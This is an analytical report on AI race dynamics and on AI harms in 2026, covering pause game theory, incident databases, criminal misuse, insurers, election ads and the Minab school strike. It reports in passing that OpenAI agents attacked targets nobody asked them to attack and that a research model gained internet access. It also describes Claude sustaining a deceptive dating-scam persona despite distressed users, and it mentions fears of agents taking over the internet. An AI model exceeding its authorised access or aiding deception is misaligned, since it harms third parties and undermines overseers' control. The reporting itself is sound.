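Two of the seven researchers behind the model belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Anyone can check the algebra, but the result depends on simplifications that the researchers acknowledge. In the model, each state makes one choice, nobody else can join the race, and a state behaves like one person. A real president has to win elections, and may care more about the next one than about a danger ten years away.

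### A worked example: when breaking an agreement pays

Even if two states agree to pause, each may be tempted to cheat. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) studies agreements that rely on AI chips with a built-in security device, which would let a state prove to others how it had used its chips. The paper's model of cheating is simple enough to work through by hand.

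The following numbers are illustrative. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state. Winning a race is worth 2, while losing it or suffering a disaster is worth 0. The first state to break the agreement wins the race with probability 0.7, because the other needs time to notice. If p is the probability that the race ends in disaster, then breaking the agreement is worth

(1 − p) × 0.7 × 2 = (1 − p) × 1.4.

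A selfish state gains by breaking the agreement when cheating is worth more than 1, which happens when the risk of disaster, p, is below about 29%. Cheating is worth 1.26 at a 10% risk, so the state cheats, but only 0.84 at a 40% risk, so it keeps the agreement.

With everything else held fixed, the cheater's chance of winning determines how much risk a state will accept to cheat. If inspectors find violations sooner and the chance falls from 0.7 to 0.6, a state gains from cheating only when the risk of disaster is below about 17%. If it falls to 0.5, cheating never benefits a state as long as there is any risk. If violations stay hidden for longer and the chance rises to 0.9, a state gains from cheating at any risk below 44%. Better inspection can therefore keep an agreement in force even between states that are not very frightened of AI.

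Aarne and Petrie prefer a lower value for winning, at most 1.5, because they doubt that states care so much about gains beyond what they already have. At that value, and with at least a 10% risk of disaster, the agreement holds unless the cheater's chance of winning exceeds about 74%. They also point out that counting defeat as equal to disaster is unrealistic. A government would probably rather lose to another country than be destroyed by AI, which makes cheating more attractive than it is in this calculation.

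The example also helps with a dispute about what kind of race this is. Below the 29% threshold, the race resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating even though both would be better off if neither did. Above it, the states face a trust dilemma, in which neither wants to cheat unless it expects the other to. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because anyone who thinks superintelligence would bring decisive military power should also expect a race for it to risk war and loss of control. This is persuasive for governments that expect both the power and the risks, but a government that expects the military power without the loss of control still has a reason to race.

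### What developers did in 2026

The race models suggest that a company will rarely slow down while its competitors continue. OpenAI did slow down in August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It paused some training for two weeks and introduced stricter monitoring. Under the new rules, described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), staff who receive an alert must stop the training run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

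Some work stayed on hold longer, including OpenAI's largest planned training run, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company paused its most capable models again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

Anthropic did not join the August pause, arguing that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that would make one necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI therefore paused without its main rival, which contradicts the simplest version of the race argument. But OpenAI had just seen its own agents attack another company, and it lost weeks, not its place in the market. This is consistent with the models, because a competitor that has seen a danger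 at first hand will give it more weight.

Progress did not slow overall. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI helping with the research.

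The published version leaves out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which Anthropic removed because it might help other developers go faster. In the 2013 model, hiding such information from rivals makes the race safer. But it also stops the public from checking how fast the company is moving, and Anthropic's own accounts have not been a good substitute. METR thought the company's August risk report understated the acceleration. In a review of an earlier report, METR (2026) had found Anthropic's conclusion about the risks of automated AI research inadequately supported, partly because the survey it relied on had weaknesses.

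On September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for this on the grounds that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei fears that a more capable group of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thinks even an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

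The plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Third, the United States and its allies would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, since the other two need the consent of others.

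Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. He added that companies could begin without waiting for legislation or an exemption from competition law, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." His company rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*, so the two companies are business partners as well as competitors.

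These endorsements were easy to give. Aditya Sinha, a public policy specialist writing in The New Indian Express, points out that none of them included a rate at which anyone would slow down. Admitting evaluators is a more substantial promise, because they can tell outsiders whether a company is keeping its other promises. As the worked example shows, a company has less to gain from cheating if others find out quickly.

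### What Washington and Beijing did

President Trump rejected the call a day later. He wanted to keep America's lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins", according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026). In the two-state model, that claim corresponds to the maximum advantage for the winner, where a pause is hardest to justify.

China's government objected for a different reason. Amodei had also asked the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, and had written that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". A foreign ministry spokesperson called this fearmongering, and the state-run *Global Times* described the essay as a Cold War playbook. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society, who asked what cooperation on safety would look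 like while the United States restricted China's computing power.

Sinha reads Amodei's plan as an example of Subversion, in which the leader slows down but fears that the follower will not. He argues that chip controls do not solve this problem, because in the model the follower stops racing only when it fears a catastrophe more. The formulas support this. Suppose uncertainty is as low as before, the winner takes everything, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both states raced or both paused. The follower then keeps racing until the harm from uncontrolled AI reaches about 3.6. If chip controls raise the leader's chance of winning to 98%, the follower keeps racing until the harm reaches about 4.1, so it is slightly less willing to stop.

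But it also matters less whether the follower races. When the leader pauses, a sprinting follower wins about 38% of the time in the first case and 8% in the second. Since 15% of such wins end in catastrophe, the overall risk falls from about 6% to 1%. Chip controls can therefore make a one-sided pause safer while making a joint pause harder to negotiate. The model does not include the resentment that chip controls cause, which Beijing's reply suggests is considerable.

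Both governments moved somewhat towards cooperation in the autumn. On September 29, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). The administration set these deadlines after dismissing the warnings in September.

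Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met twice. After the September meeting, the United States announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said in November that the two had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay under human control. The US Treasury secretary also described an agreement to keep people involved in military decisions, but Voice of America (2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the agreement appeared in no written statement.

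In the same month, the United States tightened its rules on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. So the two states are talking about safety while still competing. None of their announcements limits how fast either may develop AI.

Such a limit would be hard to enforce. Sinha compares it with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibited nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, where other states could not reliably detect them. Satellites could count the missiles covered by later arms agreements, but a data centre training a better AI looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The chips that Aarne and Petrie propose would address this problem, but states would first have to trust the design and find any large stocks of ordinary chips.

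### The race to the top

Amodei (2026) thinks competition can also make companies safer. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes how this "race to the top" works in recruitment. When people choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Anthropic asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few rejections, those companies usually become more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect, and companies can copy one another's published safety methods.

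The 2013 model poses a problem for this argument. With two teams, an enmity of 1, μ at 2 and no information about capabilities, the probability of disaster is zero. Adding a third team raises it to 33%, even if the newcomer is no more reckless than the others. A new company therefore makes the race safer only if it reduces the danger by more than its entry adds. It could do this by making its rivals less hostile, or by reducing the advantage they gain from cutting precautions. For example, if careful companies attract better staff, precautions slow them down less.

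Amodei acknowledges part of this difficulty. He says the race to the top works best for a company in the lead, but that such a company also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026) makes the objection more forcefully in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. The safety gains do not justify that race if even the best safety practices are badly inadequate.

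The evidence for the recruitment effect is mostly Amodei's own experience, though OpenAI's quick decision to match the offer on evaluators is consistent with it. Companies probably do copy visible practices that require little sacrifice. The essay gives less reason to think they would copy a slowdown that lost them customers, and Amodei wants legislation to bring that about. The proposed law would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself and slower development of frontier AI.

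### Do the leaders want rules that protect them?

When a leading company asks for regulation, its competitors may suspect that it wants protection from them. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its regulation and has it run for its own benefit. Economists call this regulatory capture. If every powerful AI model needed an expensive certificate, Anthropic and OpenAI could afford one more easily than a new company could.

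According to Sinha, a plan for the industry to regulate itself collapsed in August after the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business called Trump and argued that it would entrench the three leading developers. The investor David Sacks says that the leaders don't need permission to slow down, and that they already have a reason to prevent misaligned behaviour because they could have to pay damages. He also doubts METR's independence, because it shares investors and staff with Anthropic.

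Sinha replies that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, and that companies do not usually capture a regulator that is punishing them. This is a weak defence, because a company can quarrel with one part of a government and still benefit from rules made by another. Amodei's requests are better evidence against capture, because a company that mainly wanted protection would have asked for the opposite. Under his proposals, companies would still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had complied with the new law, and individual states could pass stricter laws in most areas.

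Sacks is right that nothing prevents a company from slowing down voluntarily, as OpenAI's pauses show. But a company that slows down alone may lose business to those that don't, and a law that binds everyone removes that penalty. A company that sincerely wanted to slow down would therefore ask for binding rules, but so would a cynical one that wanted to keep out competitors. The details of the rules matter more than the motive, because limiting how fast every company can advance keeps the current leaders ahead, while limiting only the most advanced models lets other companies catch up.

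The Hugging Face agents harmed people who were not OpenAI's customers, so customers' complaints would not have prevented the attack. Damages are also a weak restraint, because courts award them only after the harm. Sinha agrees with Sacks that courts should hold developers liable but thinks this is not enough.

The proposed evaluators are less independent than the supervisors inside banks to whom Amodei compares them. The public authority employs a bank's supervisors, whereas an AI company invites its evaluators and can withhold some of what they find. METR has still criticised Anthropic's reports in public, which is evidence that it does not simply serve the company. Public funding and a legal right of access would make its independence rely less on Anthropic's goodwill.

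### Which dangers a race increases

A race increases both kinds of danger, because "safety" in these models covers several sorts of work. A developer in a hurry may spend less time checking whether its system has learned goals that nobody intended, which makes autonomy harm more likely. It may also spend less on safeguards against bad users, which makes misuse more likely. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race between states would make both war between great powers and loss of control more likely, and would weaken liberal democracy.

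Companies that buy AI face similar pressure. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the cost of having agents do a task is falling much faster than the cost of checking their work, because checking takes people's time. A company that skips the checks keeps the savings, while part of the risk falls on others. Its competitors then have to skip them too or charge higher prices. Skipping checks may lead to ordinary mistakes, but it also gives misaligned agents more opportunity to do damage before anyone notices.

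A race probably increases harm from AI autonomy more than harm directed by people, because it leaves developers less time to find and correct unintended goals. Extra time does much less to stop a government that wants to use a well-tested system against its opponents, although it may give lawmakers a chance to restrain that government.

The two dangers are also connected. In the two-state model, the winner's advantage mostly reflects what people in the winning state could do to the loser with obedient AI, while the harm from uncontrolled AI reflects what AI could do to both states. Governments race when they fear the first more than the second, which is roughly what someone with the cynical view would advise. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned in September about AI in the hands of "hostile forces", and Trump warned about losing to China. Each fear may be reasonable, but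 a government that responds by cutting precautions makes AI itself more dangerous than it was when the government weighed the two dangers.

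## Counting the harm done with AI by criminals and companies

Models of competition can explain why people would use AI against one another, but they can't show how often people do. Evidence of how often comes from press reports, AI companies' accounts of customers they have banned, and victims' complaints to regulators and courts. These sources cover only harm that somebody noticed and chose to report, so the raw totals are easy to misread.

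### How a news story becomes an incident

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of events in which AI allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Members of the public and specialists submit reports, such as news stories, court filings and official notices. Editors group reports of the same event into one incident, so ten articles about a robotaxi crash count as one incident with ten reports. They usually add a later lawsuit over the crash to the same incident.

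Atherton and McGregor (2026) explain in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* how editors decide what to include. The source must describe a specific event that hurt someone or something, and the harm must go beyond ordinary inconvenience. Editors also ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. They do not investigate whether an allegation is true, which is why so many titles in the database contain the word "reportedly".

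A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. Editors can record a case where a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but they usually don't record one where the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. They also normally leave out errors that occur only in testing. These rules make sense for an archive of harm, but they exclude many of the early warnings a safety researcher would want. Airline crews can report such warnings through a mature confidential system, whereas *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) describes less standardised arrangements in healthcare AI and content moderation.

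### How MIT's tracker classifies the records

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to sort these records. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker covers 1,600 incidents. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) explains that the model summarises the reports of an incident and assigns it to a type of risk. The model then labels the responsible party as human, AI or other, and the cause as intentional, unintentional or other.

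In a second step, the model rates how severe the harm was. It receives only a structured description of the harm, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong ratings. The current scale in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* covers 13 kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and damage to privacy, and has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic.

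The MIT AI Risk Initiative labels about half of the incidents it tracks as intentional. Malicious actors are the largest of its seven risk types, and fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for the vast majority of that type. An earlier edition of its tracker classed 51% of incidents as intentional and 35% under malicious actors, with fraud and manipulation making up 329 of the 426 incidents in that group. Among incidents from 2025 alone, the share for malicious actors was 57%. The share of incidents labeled intentional has risen every year since 2021, as has the share attributed to people rather than to AI.

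These figures seem to favour the cynical view, but the tracker's labels do not separate human-directed harm from autonomy harm. Harm that a company carelessly does to its customers may be labelled "unintentional", although the company's negligence makes it human-directed. An incident labelled as caused by AI may be a plain mistake, such as a robotaxi driving into a flooded road. The unintentional half therefore does not measure how often AI pursues its own goals.

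The accuracy of the labels also depends on the model that assigns them. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified the same ten incidents and then settled their disagreements. The researchers compared these agreed answers with classifications of the same incidents by eight language models. On cause and intent, every model matched the agreed answers more closely than the two reviewers had initially matched each other.

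Severity was harder to judge, even for people. The reviewers' agreement scored 0.31, which statisticians conventionally call "fair", on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. A model's ratings could match the reviewers' as closely as the reviewers' matched each other's and still be unreliable. In earlier spot checks, Mylius had found that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in roughly a fifth of incidents. The reviewers' study used a very small sample of ten incidents, and the researchers plan a larger one. For now, the tracker is more useful for finding out who caused an incident than for judging how bad it was.

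### Why the totals mislead

The number of incidents depends partly on where the editors look. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 incidents they added between May and July 2026 into ten groups. Of the 25 in the group for political influence operations, 14 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports about Kosovo's election and then searched the local press for older cases, so the high count doesn't show that political deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people) are unusually common there.

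Each incident also counts once, whatever its size. One record from the same three months concerns a man in Indore, India, who lost about $2,000 to a caller with an AI-generated voice. Another concerns a platform that scam networks allegedly used, with proceeds of $75 million. The batch has 27 records of scams and related fraud, including two about fake pictures of missing dogs, but only one record of the US strike on an Iranian primary school in which an AI targeting system was reportedly involved.

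Counting victims instead of records creates another problem. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two records for 2024, with one case each, and 12 records for 2025, with between 10,014 and 110,025 cases in total. Three of the 12 summarised many cases, and one of those used figures that OpenAI had published about its own users. The jump from two cases to at least ten thousand is therefore mostly a change in what people reported.

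Mengesha and colleagues point out that any total of reported harms depends on how often people report harm, how much they use AI, and how often each use causes harm. Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that reports of AI incidents had risen by 50% in a year. If people used AI twice as much over that year and reported the same share of incidents, each use would have become a quarter less likely to cause an incident, even though the total rose.

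Press attention to AI incidents also changes. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a separate monitor that lists about 18,000 AI incidents and hazards. Its data show that these events get more coverage than before but make up a smaller share of AI news. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which examines how insurers could price the risks of AI agents, suggests that underreporting may be growing as AI becomes routine and individual failures stop being news.

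These biases matter most when the press reports one kind of incident more readily than another. Suppose that half of all reported incidents are intentional, but that journalists report unintentional ones only a third as often. For every 50 intentional incidents there are then 50 reported unintentional ones and 100 that nobody reported. The true intentional share is 50 out of 200, or 25%. The same calculation gives very different answers for other rates of reporting:

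| How often people report unintentional incidents, compared with intentional ones | True share that is intentional |
|---|---|
| A third as often | 25% |
| Half as often | 33% |
| Equally often | 50% |
| Twice as often | 67% |
| Three times as often | 75% |

It isn't obvious which row of the table is closest to the truth. Automated decisions can hurt people who never learn that AI was involved, which would make the rows near the top more accurate. But fraud victims may be too embarrassed to report it, or may never discover that the voice on the phone was artificial, and in that case the rows near the bottom would be closer. The finding that half of reported incidents are intentional is compatible with either.

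Some harm hardly appears in incident records. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a distinct event to report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclose to investors, and warns that press-based records overrepresent large companies in the English-speaking world. A small debt collector that misuses AI in a language few journalists read could go unnoticed for years.

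So the records are good evidence that people use AI to defraud one another in many countries and in many ways, but poor evidence of how the total harm from people compares with the total from other causes. Judging how serious the crime is requires a closer look at particular cases and at what the criminals could have done without AI.

### What criminals gained from AI

A theft that involved AI might have happened without it. If a gang would have robbed 150 companies without AI and robs 200 with it, the uplift from AI is 50 companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) tries to judge uplift by how much faster, larger or deeper an operation became. It covers cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage and surveillance by states as well as crimes for money.

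In the largest of the financially motivated cases, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into a series of companies. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and reached airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. One affiliate used a break-in at a software supplier to take data belonging to about 200 of the supplier's customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. In some of the group's other break-ins, mass theft followed within hours of first access.

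AI mainly saved the group time and labour. It let the affiliates work through many victims' systems without first learning how each one was set up. ShinyHunters had carried out large thefts before, so AI did not give the group a wholly new ability. Anthropic does not estimate how many of these companies the group would have robbed without AI, and probably nobody outside the group could.

AI mainly helped another criminal repeat an approach that had worked. The criminal, a Russian speaker, had stolen about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. He or she then found an approach that worked against the AI industry and tried versions of it on about thirty AI companies in four days. The aim was to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but every attempt to do so failed.

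In a third case, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group offered cheap access to Claude, secretly connected its customers to a different model and stole their account details. This counts as an AI-related crime in any list of incidents, but the fraud would work much the same way with any product that people want at a discount.

The clearest case of AI increasing what wrongdoers could do was a fraud that needed little technical skill. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps and told users they were talking to real people. Anthropic found that over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI characters talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages. A person sending one message a minute for eight hours every day would send 6,720 in two weeks, so the studio would have needed about 350 people to send as many.

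The app's operator still hired roughly one real person for every three AI characters, to make live video calls and follow users on social media so that they would believe the app was genuine. Workers could presumably have written the messages too, as they have in older romance scams, but the operator would have had to pay them, and AI made it cheap enough to try to deceive everyone who installed the app.

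Claude did what the studio wanted throughout. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, and Claude stayed in character even though its reasoning identified the harm. People directed this harm, and a less obedient model would have caused less of it.

These cases are not a fair sample of crime. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones it had found, and it sees only how people use its own models. It also wants to show regulators and customers that it catches criminals. But the criminals were not using its most capable models, so the cases may understate what criminals could do with better AI and no safeguards.

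The report notes that the most dangerous operations were not always the ones in which AI worked by itself. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. More autonomous AI let people run more attacks for less money, but people nearly always decided whom to attack and how to profit.

### What 832 banned accounts can show

A larger and less selective study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on who the user seemed to be, how much the model had contributed, and how much damage resulted or could have resulted. The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

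Most users wanted help with preparation. About two thirds used Claude to write malicious software, while only 54 of the 832 used it to move further through a network they had already entered. Those 54 had higher risk scores on average, and users overall were shifting towards work inside victims' systems. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) also reports that the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The gap is small probably because AI was doing much of the work that used to require training.

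The rise from 33% to 56% is weaker evidence than it looks. The study includes only accounts whose activity Anthropic knew well enough to classify, which may over-represent heavy users. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says company figures in general have a similar problem, because a company that spends more on catching criminals will ban more of them.

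The score also measures how worrying an account was, not whether it hurt anyone. Guru and colleagues add the parts of the score together instead of multiplying them, so a user who builds working malware scores highly even if no victim appears. This makes sense for a security team deciding what to investigate first, but it means nobody can convert the results into money lost or companies attacked. The study also has no comparison group of criminals working without AI.

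### The attacks of autumn 2026

Government figures avoid some of these problems because they start from the victims. On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers used cheap models that anyone can download, or illegally resold access to commercial models. Either group might be missing from an AI company's list of banned accounts.

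The agency said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. It thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. AI therefore endangers organisations that were safe only because nobody had bothered to attack them, while those that keep their systems up to date may notice little difference.

Japan's figures are more dramatic. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of data breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven. Observers think many of the breaches involved AI, but the regulator's total doesn't separate those from the rest. One break-in at a shared supplier could also lead several of its customers to file reports. Even so, reporting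 habits alone are unlikely to explain such a large change over a few months.

The number of known software flaws has risen as well. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports over 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck, a security company, attributes most of the increase to AI and finds that attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws.

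That percentage can be reassuring, because attackers ignored more than 98% of the flaws and many of the people finding flaws with AI want to fix them. But if the share stays at 1.4% while the total doubles, attackers are using twice as many flaws. That share of the 2025 total is fewer than 700 flaws, while the same share of 100,000 is 1,400. The share may also rise later, because criminals have had less time to use the most recently recorded flaws, and nobody can count an attack that the victim has not noticed.

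Together, these sources make a strong case that AI increased cybercrime in 2026, mostly by making it cheaper to commit. They don't yet show how much AI increased it. The British and Japanese figures are the best evidence of an increase, and Anthropic's cases show how it could have happened.

### When an insurer lets an algorithm refuse care

The cynical view predicts crime, but it also predicts that companies will use AI against people in ways that are legal, or that the companies at least argue are legal. American health insurers are a good test of this because they save money when they refuse to pay for treatment.

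In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The families allege that the company relied on these estimates to stop paying for nursing care that doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth says that the program only guides its staff, and that doctors decide what to cover under the rules of Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme for older people. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and bad faith to proceed, without deciding whether the allegations are true.

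The lawsuit alleges that the program has a 90% error rate, based on patients winning about nine in ten appeals against its refusals. The families also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, which are little evidence about the other 9,980 cases. The patients who appeal probably have the strongest cases, so the true error rate is likely to be much lower than 90%. But if even a tenth of the remaining refusals were wrong, 998 people would have lost care they were entitled to and never had the error corrected.

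It is hard to separate the harm AI adds from the harm people would have done without it. A US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's insurance business refused 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating more of its reviews. Managers could have ordered more refusals without any software. According to a 2023 investigation by the health news site STAT, managers at the subsidiary that ran nH Predict told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the program's estimate. If so, people were enforcing a precise target that the algorithm had given the company.

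Patients have also sued Cigna, another insurer, over a system that compares the diagnosis on a claim with the tests the company will pay for. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used it to refuse more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending ten minutes on each claim would have taken them 50,000 hours. Cigna says the system is simple sorting software, not AI, and helps doctors get paid faster.

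Cigna's defence, if correct, weakens the case against AI more than the case against insurers. A company does not need advanced AI to refuse claims in bulk, so some of the harm people now blame on AI would have happened anyway. Better AI could make refusals more persuasive and harder to contest, but it could also help patients write appeals.

Under the tests for sorting cases, a wrong estimate by nH Predict is an ordinary mistake as long as nobody at the company knows about it. It becomes human-directed harm once managers learn that the program's estimates are leading to refusals of necessary care and keep using it because refusals save money. The families are trying to prove that this happened. An incident database might count the whole dispute as one record, even if it concerns thousands of patients.

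### Election advertising in 2026

Political campaigns in the United States and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the November 2026 midterm elections, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026), which cites the journalism institute Poynter. That was more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, which implies they spent less than about $62,000 that year. About 90% of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party.

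Much of this was legal. The Federal Election Commission decided in 2024 not to write special rules for AI in campaign advertising, and state laws on labelling it differ. By October 11, the Wesleyan Media Project, which studies political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports that more than 70% of them did not disclose the use of AI.

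The $187 million measures how much campaigns paid to show the advertisements, not how much harm they did. Some advertisements used AI only to replace stock footage, for example with an artificial picture of a wheat field, which deceives nobody about anything important. Others were deepfakes, including one that showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a monologue they never gave. A campaign that meant well towards voters would be willing to replace stock footage but not to make deepfakes, so only the deepfakes are clearly human-directed harm.

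Campaigns have long used misleading quotations and edited video. AI makes it cheaper to produce a false scene that looks real, though it doesn't lower the price of airtime. Campaigns could already hire an impersonator and a film crew, but few did, because it was expensive and the result rarely looked convincing. Finding out whether the new advertisements changed any votes would require comparing similar voters who did and did not see them, which can't be done with the spending figures in broadcasters' receipts.

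## Judging the harm done with AI by governments and by people seeking power

People harmed by a government often have less recourse than a fraud victim who can go to the police or a patient who can sue an insurer, because the government writes the laws, employs the police and decides which documents stay secret. Much of what it does to them may also be legal. Someone whose calls the security services record may never find out, so journalists may never report it and the AI Incident Database may never list it.

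Governments can keep the causes of a harm secret even when the harm itself is publicly known. In July 2026, members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings on a missile strike that had hit a girls' school in Iran (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not published them by late November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Evidence about governments therefore comes mostly from leaks, court cases, foreign investigators and the companies whose products governments use. This evidence is too patchy for a reliable count of cases, so each case has to be judged individually.

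### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One was an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people there, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. Iranian state media put the death toll at 168.

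The planners used Maven, Palantir's targeting software, which combines more than 150 sources of data such as satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals, recommends weapons, and assembles plans for strikes. Anthropic's Claude, built into Maven, helped rank targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). In earlier wars, staff had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, but Maven cut much of that work to minutes.

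The error predated the software. The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017 walls separated it from the base and it had its own entrances, and a satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls beside a soccer pitch. An American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a military facility when planners entered it into Maven, which recommended it as a target for the first day.

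People then reviewed the target and missed the mistake. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) explains that confidence in the military label stayed high throughout. Each reviewer could reject the target, but all of them worked from the same wrong information. The Pentagon also had fewer specialists whose job was to look for civilians. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut several of these teams by roughly 90%, and the team at the command that ran the strikes had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site.

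The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. In September, investigators appointed by the UN Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe that it had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. They also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The conclusion about the point of impact is consistent with the officials' account, since planners could have chosen the building by mistake.

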